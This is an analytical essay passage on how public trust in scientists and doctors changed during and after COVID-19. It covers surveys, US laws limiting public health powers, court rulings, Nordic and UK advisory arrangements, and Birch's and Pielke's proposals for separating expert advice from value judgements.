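Trust in doctors seems to have fallen sharply during the pandemic. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues surveyed more than 443,000 American adults between April 2020 and January 2024 for *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The share who trusted physicians and hospitals "a lot" fell from 71.5% to 40.1%, with declines in every demographic group. Esty's *Is There a Crisis of Trust in Science and Medicine?* (2025) reports that the share was still just over 40% in April 2025.

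These figures count only people who chose the highest of four answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* reanalysed the same data and found that before 2023 the share answering "a lot" fell by 22 points, but the share answering either "a lot" or "some" fell by only 6. Most of the people who lost trust in that period went from trusting doctors a lot to trusting them somewhat. Perlis and his co-authors also surveyed an online panel of volunteers, and in August 2022 they changed the question from the handling of the outbreak to whether doctors "do what is right". In Annenberg's own random-sample surveys from 2021–23, 82% to 90% of people with a regular health provider trusted what that provider told them.

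Trust in scientists was fairly high in the rest of the world. Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.62, and no country had a low average. People rated scientists highest for competence (4.02) and lowest for openness to other people's views (3.33). While 78% thought scientists were qualified, only 56% thought most of them cared about people's wellbeing.

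Most respondents also approved of scientists being involved in politics, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate particular policies. Because Cologna and her co-authors ran the survey once, after the worst of the pandemic, it can't show whether trust had fallen. But the results are evidence against the idea that lockdowns left the public generally hostile to experts.

### Laws against health officials

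State legislators went further than one might expect from public opinion. By late 2021, lawmakers in all 50 US states had proposed bills to curb public health powers, and at least 26 states had passed laws that permanently weakened them, according to a Kaiser Health News review described in Western Today's *Most states have cut back public health powers amid pandemic*. At least 16 states limited officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation, and at least 17 banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports or made it easier to avoid them (Becker's Hospital Review's *At least 26 states have limited public health powers during pandemic*). Researchers at Temple University counted 21 states with new limits on emergency authority, presumably because they used a narrower definition.

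Some of these laws gave the final decision to elected politicians. Route Fifty's *These 8 States Passed Legislation to Limit Public Health Officials’ Authority* (2021) reported that Ohio let its legislature override the health department's emergency orders, and Montana let local governing bodies change or rescind those of local health boards. In North Dakota, elected officials have to approve a health officer's emergency actions. David Estlund would find little to object to, since a legislature that delegates power to a health officer can take it back. The drawback is delay, since infections can double several times before legislators can meet.

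Other laws banned particular measures no matter who ordered them. According to The Nation's Health, Tennessee barred both health officials and the governor from requiring COVID-19 vaccination. Montana stopped health boards from using emergency orders to limit attendance at religious services. A law like Montana's fixes in advance how much weight religious gatherings get against the risk of disease, even for diseases nobody has seen yet. Legislators who thought religious services were worth the risk from COVID-19 might judge differently if a virus killed one infected child in ten, but the health board would have to wait for them to change the law.

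The number of laws doesn't reliably show how many people distrusted experts. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backing, promoted a model bill to restrict emergency powers, and it seems to have inspired dozens of state bills, according to KFF Health News' *Underfunded and Under Threat*. Opposition to the bills was sometimes weak for practical reasons. When North Dakota's legislature took up its bills in January 2021, the state had no health director to argue against them, because three had resigned the year before.

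Many of the restrictions on public health powers are still in force. Michigan Public's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) counts at least 15 laws in 11 states that make it harder to declare a public health emergency. Officials need such a declaration to bring in extra staff and cut red tape, neither of which restricts anyone's liberty. Lawrence Gostin, who studies public health law at Georgetown University, says the country is "in a much weaker position" to handle an emergency than it was before COVID-19.

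### Judges who are not scientists

During the pandemic, courts had to decide how far to defer to experts. In *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, in May 2020, the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down most of the state's stay-at-home order. The majority objected to the power of "one unelected official", Andrea Palm, who ran the state health department. They ruled that she had exceeded her legal powers and skipped the rulemaking procedure, which gives legislators a chance to object. Their ruling did not depend on disputing her epidemiology, and they left her closure of the schools in place.

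The US Supreme Court at first deferred to state officials. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, also in May 2020, a church challenged California's limit on attendance at worship, which was 25% of a building's capacity or 100 people, whichever was lower. The Court voted five to four not to block the limit. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that unelected judges lacked the "background, competence, and expertise to assess public health" and weren't accountable to the people.

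Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Court blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with many infections, again by five to four. The majority agreed that they were not public health experts, but said that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten". New York's limits were much stricter than California's, and Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, so the different outcome doesn't show that the justices had lost faith in epidemiologists.

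The South Bay church returned to the Court in February 2021, when California was banning indoor worship in most of the state. This time the Court lifted the ban, six to three, though it let the state keep a 25% capacity limit and a ban on singing. Justice Elena Kagan began her dissent, "Justices of this Court are not scientists." She argued that California had treated worship like other activities in which people sit together indoors for a long time, and that the majority was replacing the experts' judgement with its own. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the justices were of course not scientists, but they could not "abandon the field when government officials with experts in tow" infringed a constitutional liberty.

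Kagan was right about the risk, because whether people catch the virus more easily at a service than in a shop is a question for epidemiologists, and judges had no good reason to overrule them. But epidemiologists can't say how many infections a religious service is worth. Roberts, who had deferred to California in May, now voted to lift the ban, and wrote that a limit of zero worshippers in even the largest cathedral reflected "insufficient appreciation or consideration of the interests at stake".

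Judges have no special insight into those interests either. Their authority to protect worship comes from the First Amendment, which gives religion a protection that restaurants don't have. Kagan's best reply was that if the Court was wrong and people died, life tenure would protect the justices from the consequences, while a governor would have to face the voters.

### Threats, promotions and the 2026 hearing

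Some of the backlash targeted individual advisers. Jonathan Van-Tam told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that people had threatened to cut his family's throats, and that the police had suggested they move out of their home for a while. In June 2021 two men grabbed Chris Whitty in a London park and filmed it. One went to prison for eight weeks. In Bismarck, North Dakota, the public health director, Renae Moch, testified against a bill to prohibit mask mandates, and told KFF Health News that opposing such bills seemed dangerous as well as time-consuming. Whether or not advisers overstepped their role, nobody deserves threats or assault, which are likely to discourage careful people from taking these jobs.

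Several critics of lockdown rose to high office. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, as director of the National Institutes of Health, a post Francis Collins once held. Martin Kulldorff, who wrote the declaration with him, chaired the federal government's vaccine advisory committee for part of 2025. Marty Makary, a surgeon who had criticised vaccine mandates, became head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though he had left by August 2026. They owed these posts to Donald Trump's election victory and to his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., so their appointments are only indirect evidence of what the public thought about lockdowns.

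Anthony Fauci's treatment was harsher. On 29 July 2026 he appeared before a Senate committee under a subpoena from its chairman, Rand Paul, and invoked the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give evidence that could incriminate them. Popli (2026), in *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID*, reports that Fauci had testified to Congress hundreds of times over four decades without ever invoking it. Fauci said the hearing's only purpose was to get him to say something that could put him "behind bars", as Paul had publicly promised.

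President Biden had pardoned Fauci in advance for his conduct in office, but the pardon would not cover a false statement at a new hearing. Kennedy had said that week that Fauci could face a perjury prosecution. Paul answered that there was no risk "if you tell the truth". Paul had also released about 1,100 pages of Fauci's pandemic diary, which he said contradicted Fauci's public testimony. Refusing to answer is not an admission of guilt, and a truthful witness might well have followed the same legal advice.

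The hearing is weak evidence that Fauci's value judgements caused the anger against him. Paul mainly accused Fauci of misleading Congress about American funding for virus research in Wuhan and about where the virus came from, which Fauci denies. This dispute is about facts and honesty, and it would exist even if nobody had recommended school closures.

### Did disguised value judgements cause the distrust?

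If experts lost trust by passing off their own priorities as science, trust should have fallen most among people with different priorities. This happened in the United States, where Republicans tended to care more about keeping schools and businesses open, and their confidence in scientists fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. We would expect this from Matthew Bennett's account, in which recommendation trust depends on shared values.

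Partisanship would produce the same pattern. In January 2019, before the pandemic, Republicans were already 30 points less likely than Democrats to want scientists active in policy debates. In October 2024 the gap was 32 points. The pandemic therefore can't have created the disagreement about scientists' authority, although it may have turned an existing suspicion of their role into doubts about their motives. A Republican restaurant owner who stopped trusting Fauci in 2021 might have done so because he gave too little weight to her livelihood, or because the politicians and presenters she liked were attacking him. Many people probably had both reasons.

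Partial evidence from other countries suggests that closing schools on expert advice was not enough by itself to turn conservatives against scientists. Most of the world closed its schools in 2020, usually on expert advice, yet Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between trust in scientists and a liberal or conservative outlook in 48 countries. In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Cologna and colleagues suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than voters' own ideology. Studies have found that trust fell during the pandemic in France and Italy as well as the United States, according to *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*. In China, which had some of the strictest lockdowns in the world, a large study cited by Perlis and colleagues found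 that trust in physicians rose markedly, though respondents may have been wary of criticising the official response.

Republicans' confidence fell from 85% to 77% between April and November 2020, a period that includes the first reopening disputes and the open letter about the George Floyd protests. It fell another 14 points, to 63%, by December 2021. Most of the fall therefore came in the year when Joe Biden became president, vaccines became widely available, and employers and governments began to require them. This suggests that vaccine mandates or the change of president did more damage than the first lockdowns. But many American schools were still closed in early 2021, and people can take months to decide that they were misled.

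Vaccine mandates can't be cleanly separated from value disputes as a cause of the backlash, because whether a nurse should lose her job for refusing a vaccine is itself a value judgement.

The changing advice on masks raises the same problem. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told people to stop buying masks because they didn't protect the general public, and in April the CDC recommended that everybody wear a cloth one. The advice changed partly because officials had learned more. But they had also worried that hospitals would run out of masks, and Fauci later acknowledged that this influenced the early advice. Officials could have said, "Masks may help you, but nurses need them more." By telling people that masks didn't work, they presented a judgement about who should get masks as a fact about masks. Someone who felt deceived in April was reacting to both the reversal and the disguised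 value judgement.

Americans lost trust in several other groups as well as scientists. Between April 2020 and autumn 2023, confidence in scientists fell by 14 points in Pew's surveys, compared with 17 for school principals, 13 for business leaders, and 9 each for the police, the military and religious leaders. Principals had to enforce closures and mask rules, so anger about those may explain part of their fall. It is harder to see why scientists' value judgements would reduce confidence in the military, so a more general cause probably explains part of the decline in trust in scientists too.

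Confidence in American health agencies has also kept falling long after the lockdowns. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* describes Annenberg surveys in which the share of adults who trusted health information from the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health fell from 74–76% in 2024 to 60–62% in February 2026. The advisers of 2020 can hardly be the main cause of this decline, because it came after the Trump administration had replaced the agencies' leaders, and in the same survey 67% of adults had confidence in the agencies' career scientists but only 43% in their leaders.

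The losses people suffered in the pandemic don't by themselves explain who stopped trusting scientists. The virus killed Black Americans at higher rates than white Americans, but Kennedy and Kikuchi report that Black Americans have about as much confidence in scientists now as they had five years ago, while white Republicans' confidence fell from 85% to 64%. Still, people who lost a parent or a business might blame the experts who were supposed to protect them, and loss may have mattered a great deal for some, such as those whose businesses closed.

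Perlis and his co-authors asked people with little trust in doctors and hospitals to explain why, and used a language model to sort 200 of the answers into themes. Thirty-five per cent said medicine put money before patients, and 27.5% described poor care or negligence. Another 13.5% mentioned outside influences and agendas, which might include politics. Few seem to have complained that doctors imposed their values on others, but the question was about doctors and hospitals, which didn't write the lockdown rules.

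Pew asked more directly about values, with a question on whether research scientists "don't pay attention to the moral values of society". The share agreeing rose only from 32% in 2019 to 36% in 2024, while the share who thought scientists were good communicators fell by nine points and the share who thought they focused on real-world problems fell by ten. If resentment of scientists' value judgements had been the main cause of the backlash, we would expect responses to the moral values question to have changed most. However, people don't always know why they have stopped trusting someone, and some respondents may have taken "moral values" to mean issues such as cloning rather than pandemic policy.

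Perlis blames misinformation for much of the decline. He told Esty that there had been "a concerted effort to cause people not to trust science", though he also criticised his own profession for definitive statements that it later had to withdraw. False claims about vaccines did spread widely, but people who already distrust doctors are more likely to believe them, so distrust and belief in false claims would go together even if misinformation had little effect of its own. In a study of seven European countries, *Outsciencing the scientists*, people who distrusted scientists appealed to evidence much as people who trusted them did, so distrust is probably not simply a rejection of science.

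### What experiments add

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign what participants hear. One of the experiments most relevant to the value explanation tested the effect of the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden. Floyd Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told a random half of his participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who heard about it trusted *Nature* much less, were less likely to request its articles on vaccines, and had less trust in scientists in general. Biden supporters hardly changed their views. So scientists who take sides can lose the trust of people on the other side, even on factual questions. However, an endorsement is much more openly partisan than a recommendation to close schools, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

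Experts who state their values openly may still lose some people's trust. In *Values in environmental research* (2017), Kevin Elliott and colleagues showed people statements by an invented scientist about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They found preliminary evidence that the scientist seemed less credible when she acknowledged her values. The effect depended on whether readers shared those values and whether her conclusion went against those values. Zhang's participants also reacted to values that *Nature* had stated openly. Disguising a value judgement may therefore protect an adviser's reputation for a while, which helps explain why people do it.

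Admitting uncertainty has a similar short-term drawback. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasising the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections reduced trust in some settings, and playing it down could raise support at first. But when the projections later changed, that increase shrank and could become a decrease. Advisers who expect to revise their estimates, as anyone did in March 2020, therefore have a self-interested reason to admit uncertainty, in addition to honesty.

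Some people also want experts to take charge. Post, Bienzeisler and Lohöfener surveyed 1,513 Germans in April 2020 for *A desire for authoritative science?* (2021). Those who wanted definite information and thought of scientific knowledge as fixed tended to want scientists to dominate policymaking, while those who wanted to form their own opinions rejected the idea. Around the same time, Armin Laschet, the premier of Germany's most populous state, said in a radio interview that virologists would not tell him what decisions he had to make. He was right, but social media users accused him of ignoring science.

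The existing evidence is not enough to isolate the cause of the distrust. The pandemic, the restrictions, the mandates, a bitter presidential election and many false claims all reached Americans within about two years, and researchers could not randomly assign people to an adviser who was open about how they weighed competing values. Experts' overreach on value questions probably caused some of the distrust, since Zhang's experiment shows that such an effect is possible and trust fell most among people whose priorities differed from the advisers'. This overreach explains the fall in support for scientists making policy better than it explains the fall in trust. The best evidence for this is that Democrats continued to trust scientists after 2020 but became less willing to see them in policy debates.

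## How can advice be given without settling the tradeoff?

People who trust scientists but don't want them making policy need a way for advisers to tell ministers what they know while leaving ministers to weigh the tradeoffs. Governments tried several arrangements in 2020, most of which official reviews later criticised.

### Who decided in Sweden, Denmark and Norway

Sweden's ministers left most of the early decisions to the Public Health Agency. In its final report, summarized in Swedish Government (2022), the commission that reviewed the response criticized ministers for "too one-sided a dependence" on the agency's assessments, for which its director-general alone was ultimately responsible. It thought ministers should have led every part of the response from the start. According to The Local, it also thought they should have consulted other specialists in infectious disease and public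 health, but the health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected this criticism. Prime Minister Stefan Löfven began trying to take charge only at the end of October 2020.

Other epidemiologists might have filled gaps in the agency's knowledge, but they would have had no more authority than the agency to decide how much income or liberty Swedes should give up to prevent a death. The commission's call for ministers to lead addresses that problem.

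On 11 March 2020, Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that schools would close and that public employees without critical jobs would be sent home. She told viewers that the authorities recommended this. But the national health authority had not recommended anything so sweeping, and an expert group commissioned by the Danish parliament reported in January 2021 that the shutdown had been a political decision.

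Frederiksen was entitled to go further than her advisers, but by attributing the decision to them, she made it harder for voters to hold her responsible for it. A Dane who objected to the closures would have blamed officials who had wanted milder measures.

Norway's Directorate of Health closed schools, nurseries and many businesses on its own authority on 12 March 2020. In April 2021, the Coronavirus Commission found that the constitution reserved a decision of such importance to the government. The commission broadly approved of how Norway had handled the pandemic, so it objected mainly to who had made the decision.

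### Scotland's four harms

On 23 April 2020 the Scottish Government published a framework that named four harms: direct harm from COVID-19, harm to people who missed other health care, harm to society and harm to the economy. Nicola Sturgeon told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the framework gave her government "a rational basis for considering often conflicting harms".

The framework ensured that ministers considered schooling and income as well as infections, but it didn't specify how much weight to give each. Hallett found that the Scottish cabinet always put controlling infections first. Taken literally, that rule would require closing every school in Scotland for a month to prevent one infection, because the other three harms would matter only when two policies controlled the virus equally well. No government did this, so Scottish ministers must have used other weights that they never wrote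 down.

Kate Forbes, the finance secretary, defended the priority by arguing that the other harms would end sooner if the government suppressed infections. This is a factual prediction, and it may often have been right. But Hallett thought it discouraged ministers from looking for measures that struck a better balance. Forbes herself said the government often paid people to cope with the harm from restrictions when it might have avoided the harm, for instance by investing earlier in technology for schools.

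Scotland was also slow to put the framework into practice. The group of senior officials responsible for applying it first met in late October 2020. The main scientific advisory group had no experts in health economics or ethics.

The UK government had no such framework. Alex Thomas, the Inquiry's expert witness, described its decision-making as "a 'tug-of-war' rather than a search for the best outcome". The health department argued for controlling the virus and the Treasury for opening the economy, and Boris Johnson often had to choose between them. Even a list of harms without weights is better, because the same officials then at least have to consider every harm.

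### Did countries differ over values or over evidence?

Sweden's lighter restrictions were partly the result of different values. According to Bloomberg's *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation’s Initial Response* (2022), the Public Health Agency argued that a government should consider all aspects of public health. The inquiry commission noted that Swedes had kept more of their personal freedom than people in many other countries.

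But the same commission thought that Sweden should have chosen "more rigorous and intrusive" measures in February and March 2020. Euronews (2022) reports that the commission criticised the failure to close restaurants and shopping centres even briefly, and the early rejection of face masks. Valuing liberty can explain keeping restaurants open, but it hardly explains advising against masks, which restrict people very little. The agency seems instead to have doubted that masks worked.

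Bloomberg says that Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021. Someone could therefore have favoured its approach because they expected voluntary measures to provide most of the protection, without being unusually willing to accept deaths.

Britain and the Netherlands are a clearer case of changing beliefs. Hodges, Caperchione and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, report that both governments hesitated to impose severe measures in early March because they expected herd immunity. Both abandoned that approach before the end of the month. A country's values don't change that quickly, so the reversals must have come mostly from new estimates and from options that ministers had not seriously considered.

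Differences between the Nordic countries' policies also depended on who made the decisions. Denmark's health authority, like Sweden's, favoured milder measures than the Danish government adopted. If Frederiksen had deferred to her officials as Löfven did to his, Danish policy in March might have looked much more like Sweden's, even if Danes had valued and known the same things.

### Birch's case for light advice

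In *Science and policy in extremis*, Jonathan Birch (2021) distinguishes light from heavy advice to try to specify what advisers should leave out. Light advice has forms like "If you do this, then we expect this to happen", while heavy advice has the form "Do this". An adviser giving light advice might say that closing secondary schools for four weeks would probably prevent 2,000 hospital admissions and make each pupil miss twenty days of lessons (invented figures), without recommending whether to close them.

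Birch's concern is democratic accountability. He calls the decision whether to close schools a mixed judgement because it depends on both scientific facts and values. If advisers make that judgement and recommend closure, voters can't remove them for giving education too little weight. If a minister then accepts the recommendation, the only reason he can give the public is that he trusted his advisers. Nobody has to defend how the values were weighed, which Birch calls an accountability gap.

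Neil Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that SAGE "does not recommend policy". Birch checks this against SAGE's documents and finds that it was mostly true until the end of February. A draft of 26 February left it to politicians to decide whether to start with strict measures and relax them later, or start with mild ones and add more. A draft of 4 March said that SAGE had not recommended any package of interventions.

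The next day SAGE advised that "the science supports" isolating people with symptoms and their households, and shielding vulnerable people about two weeks later. Birch places this phrase on the border between light and heavy advice. Much like the ministers' slogan, it presents the choice of one policy as a scientific finding. By 9 March a draft described a limited set of measures as "ideal". A week later the modelling sub-group agreed that a much stricter strategy "should be followed as soon as practical".

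One objection is that even light advice contains value judgements. Advisers must choose which effects to estimate and which policies to mention, and, as Heather Douglas argued, values also affect the estimates. Birch accepts this. In a later blog post, Birch says that advice can't be completely neutral, but describes it as politically neutral if it avoids contested value judgements, such as how much economic cost a country should accept to save a life.

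He answers that some value judgements affect the decision much more than others. Bolding a sentence is a value judgement of a sort, but it rarely changes a policy. Advisers can avoid the judgements the whole decision depends on, even if they can't avoid all of them.

However, the value of light advice depends on which options it covers, because leaving one out can matter as much as recommending one. The modellers had neglected lockdown in early March, so even light advice based on their work could have steered ministers away from it.

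### The honest broker

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke compares giving policy advice to helping a visitor decide where to eat. An "issue advocate" directs the visitor to one restaurant. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" describes the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose by taste and budget. Pielke objects to "stealth" advocates, who promote a policy while claiming only to report the science, but not to scientists who campaign for one openly.

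He also explains when a wide range of options is unnecessary. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so accurate information about its path more or less settles what to do, but no amount of information settles a dispute about abortion in the same way. The situation in March 2020 was much like the tornado. By January 2021, when ministers were deciding whether to close primary schools again, people who agreed about the danger disagreed about how much children should give up.

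An honest broker still can't describe every option, because measures can be combined in too many ways. Somebody has to decide which combinations deserve a minister's attention. Even a committee has to leave some out, but Pielke thinks one whose members have different backgrounds will usually choose better than one person, because each member is likely to notice options that the others dismiss.

Withholding a recommendation is difficult in practice because leaders ask their advisers, "What would you do?" A prime minister who has just read six options may be exasperated to hear that choosing between them is not a scientific question, and may turn to someone with fewer scruples about answering. Johnson's former aide Dominic Cummings told the Inquiry that in March 2020 Johnson kept changing his mind "according to who he spoke to last". If a scientist declines to recommend anything to a leader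 like that, the next person he speaks to may in effect make the decision.

She could instead answer conditionally: "If your priority is to keep the hospitals from overflowing, I'd close the pubs and the secondary schools. If you want the schools open, you'll need to reduce transmission some other way, and I'm less sure that will be enough." This gives him practical help and leaves the choice of priority to him. If he presses her for her own view, she can give it and say which values it depends on, but she should not let him announce it afterwards as the scientific advice.

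### When may advisers simply say what to do?

Birch makes an exception for grave emergencies, when a significant fraction of a country's people are in immediate danger and it has no adequate plan. He draws on the philosopher Michael Walzer's view that a political leader may break ordinary moral rules to avert a catastrophe. Birch argues that an adviser may similarly give heavy advice if she is justified in believing that one action is the best way to avert a terrible outcome, if a neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to take that action, and if the outcome is bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability.

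Birch thinks the advisers who pressed for strong measures between 16 and 18 March met these conditions. Hospitals seemed likely to overflow, ministers might misunderstand the figures or resist an embarrassing U-turn, and hundreds of thousands of lives were at risk. Critics reply that the modelling was too tentative to justify such a recommendation. Birch answers that several models and the news from Lombardy and Wuhan all supported the expectation that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

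The advice of 5 March poses a harder problem. SAGE was steering ministers away from the strictest measures because it expected suppression in spring to lead to a disastrous wave in autumn. Its members also believed they were averting a catastrophe. Birch replies that this belief was not justified because it rested on pessimistic assumptions, including that no vaccine would arrive in time and that measures could last only a few months.

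That may be right, but the people who had to apply the test had also made the assumptions. A wrongly confident adviser will usually think her confidence is justified. The second condition is also easy to abuse, because it lets an adviser abandon neutral advice when she expects ministers to disagree with her.

Birch proposes a safeguard that helps with the first of these problems. Advisers who recommend a policy should also describe the circumstances in which ministers would bitterly regret adopting it, so that ministers know what risk they are taking. SAGE could have warned on 5 March that if a vaccine came sooner than expected, its preferred strategy would have led to tens of thousands of deaths that stricter measures would have prevented. Advisers recommending school closures could have warned that if most infections had gone unnoticed and the country was already close to herd immunity,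 children would suffer for nothing, and then explained why they thought this very unlikely.

Birch also applies the exception to September 2020, where it is less convincing. On 21 September SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures: a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, advice to work from home, a ban on households mixing indoors at home, the closure of all pubs, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers, and online university teaching. The government adopted only the advice to work from home, along with milder measures of its own, such as cutting the limit on wedding guests from 30 to 15. Birch thinks SAGE should have told ministers to adopt all five, because ministers could then have rejected them only by openly ignoring their scientists.

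The delay did great harm. Hallett notes that infections and deaths rose during the six weeks between scientists' first advice to impose restrictions and Johnson's announcement of the second lockdown. But by September ministers had six months' experience of the virus, and their list of options plainly included a lockdown. They understood the choice, even though they made it badly, and voters could judge them for it. In March there had been some reason to fear that ministers didn't understand the choice at all.

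The autumn also shows why ministers should not influence the scientists' estimates. That summer, officials and modellers had drawn up a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meant to describe the worst that might realistically happen. It assumed that unspecified measures in mid-September would bring R down to about 1 and hold infections steady until the end of October. SPI-M-O recorded that ministers had agreed to this. No such measures followed, and infections kept rising. Birch's rule is that politicians may tell modellers which measures they are willing to impose, but not how well those measures will work.

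### Letting the public question the experts

Birch and Pielke rely on advisers to restrain themselves, but the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk would rather have others challenge them. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021) she revives an idea from the 1960s, the science court. Experts on opposing sides of a scientific dispute that matters for policy would present their evidence and cross-examine each other in public. The original proposal had scientists as judges, but Pamuk wants a jury of ordinary citizens. She also wants expert committees to make their disagreements public.

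A science court might have improved the argument between the Great Barrington Declaration and the John Snow Memorandum in October 2020. The Declaration's opponents could have asked Jay Bhattacharya how he would protect a grandmother who shares a flat with three schoolchildren. He could have asked them how many months of school they would give up while waiting for a vaccine, and why. Instead, each side mostly published statements and collected signatures.

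Juries can be swayed by a confident speaker, though, and giving two sides equal time can make a fringe view look respectable. Hodges and colleagues warn that people who hear that experts disagree may conclude that experts don't know anything. A court would be much better suited to slow questions, such as whether to keep closing schools in a second winter, than to questions ministers must answer within days.

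Citizens can also deliberate about the values directly. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people spend several days hearing evidence and arguing before they make recommendations. Members could discuss how much schooling they would give up to protect older people, and hear from teachers and grandparents before answering. The Dutch consultation of 2020 showed that a government can ask simpler questions of this kind in about a week, though its participants didn't have to defend their answers to each other.

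The best time for a parliament to debate its priorities, with an assembly's help, is before an emergency. Birch's exception applies only when a country has no adequate plan, so advisers would have fewer occasions to use it if that debate had already happened. People might change their minds once a real virus arrived, and ministers would have to allow for that, but they would still have a better starting point than a guess.

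The Swedish academy's expert group, which recommended compulsory masks and praised lockdown, ended its report by calling for a "deep ethical discussion about objectives and consequences in a pandemic". Angner agrees that this discussion is needed, but it would have been more useful before the group made its recommendations.

### One agreed view, several options

SAGE's minutes gave ministers a single consensus view because Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the UK's response to swine flu had recommended that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE aimed to describe the central scientific view and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it.

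The minutes often failed to show that spread of opinion. They left out minority opinions, which Mark Woolhouse thought may have given "an impression of groupthink", and only occasionally stated how confident SAGE was in its conclusions. Whitty said that SAGE should have stated its confidence from the beginning. He and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson in person, but this helped only people who were in the room or saw a good record of the conversation. Officials from other departments could observe SAGE's debates and challenge the minutes afterwards, but Hallett was unsure whether they felt able to.

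She nevertheless concluded that the consensus system had worked well on balance. This was partly because, as Jonathan Van-Tam had argued, conflicting opinions might leave a prime minister relying on one scientist. For future emergencies, she wants the minutes to record how confident the group is and where the uncertainty comes from. She also wants advisers to give ministers a range of options to choose from.

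A menu need not cause the confusion that Van-Tam feared, because scientists can agree on one set of estimates for several policies. Here is a small example with invented figures:

| Four-week measure | Hospital admissions prevented | Confidence | School days lost per pupil | Fall in monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pubs and restaurants | 2,000–4,000 | Medium | 0 | 1–2% |
| Close secondary schools | 1,500–5,000 | Low | 20 | 0.5–1% |
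| Do both | 3,500–8,000 | Low | 20 | 1.5–3% |

The scientists and economists who produce such a table take a joint position on each row. But a minister who reads it can't claim that science requires him to close the schools, because he can see that closing them would trade twenty days of lessons for an uncertain number of hospital beds.

He would also need to know what would happen if he did nothing. Hallett recommends that the Treasury prepare to model such alternatives from the start of the next pandemic, with outside help if necessary. She also wants governments to publish the minutes of expert groups, and economic and social advice as well as scientific advice, unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security or personal safety.

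Preparing a menu takes time, and infections can grow quickly in the meantime. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling sub-group, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by at most two days. In early March 2020 SAGE assumed that infections doubled every four to six days. At that rate they grow by 26% to 41% in two days, so taking another two days to prepare a menu would be a serious delay. Hallett thought that recording every variant of opinion would have taken much too long.

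Most of a menu can be prepared before an emergency, though. Officials know they may want to close schools or restaurants in the next pandemic, and they can work out beforehand what each closure would do to children's learning or restaurant workers' incomes. When a new virus arrives, modellers can add its effects. A rough menu with wide ranges would also be quicker to produce than a precise one, and would better reflect the uncertainty of the first weeks.

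Advisers can't draw up a sensible menu of options unless ministers say what they are trying to achieve. Angela McLean told the Inquiry that after the first lockdown the UK government aimed to keep R below 1 but never said how many infections it would tolerate, which she called "only half a strategy". With R at 0.95, a country might have 500 new infections a day or 50,000, which would lead to 5 deaths a day or 500 if 1% of infected people die. Hallett found that the government did not set out an adequate framework for lifting restrictions until the third lockdown, in early 2021.

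### What the UK government has agreed to

In its March 2026 response, the UK Government (2026) broadly agreed with the Inquiry's recommendations. It has drafted plans for a central taskforce to bring together evidence for ministers, and during 2026 it will refresh its register of experts to include a wider range of disciplines and backgrounds. The Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report* notes that Hallett criticised the previous taskforce for being closed to outside voices, so the new one will need to be open to them as well as better placed within government.

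Ministers were more cautious about publishing advice. SAGE's guidance now says that its papers and minutes will come out "as and when appropriate", and officials will try to release them as soon as practicable. The response leaves decisions about publishing technical advice in general to "the government of the day", which may consider how mature the advice is and "public opinion". It is reasonable to hold back a half-finished estimate that could set off panic buying. But "public opinion" is a much broader reason for withholding advice than those Hallett suggested, and a minister could use it to hide an economic forecast that embarrassed him. The response makes no firm promise to publish economic advice.

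It also says little about several of the changes that would do most to keep value judgements visible. Confidence ratings, the menu of options and the Treasury's modelling of alternatives appear in the body of Hallett's report but not among her 19 formal recommendations. The government concentrated on those 19 and passed her other findings to policy teams. A separate pandemic strategy does promise a "suite of policy options" for future restrictions, with ways to reduce their unequal effects. This could resemble Hallett's menu if officials include each option's harms as well as its effect on infections.

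The government refused Hallett's recommendation for a law requiring officials in England to assess how their decisions would affect children's rights. Ministers replied that a legal duty might turn these assessments into "a mechanical recitation of points". Any compulsory form does carry that risk, but in March 2020 all four UK governments closed their schools without any detailed assessment. Even a mechanical one would at least have shown decision-makers the harm to children.

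## What carries over to AI advisers trusted for their predictions?

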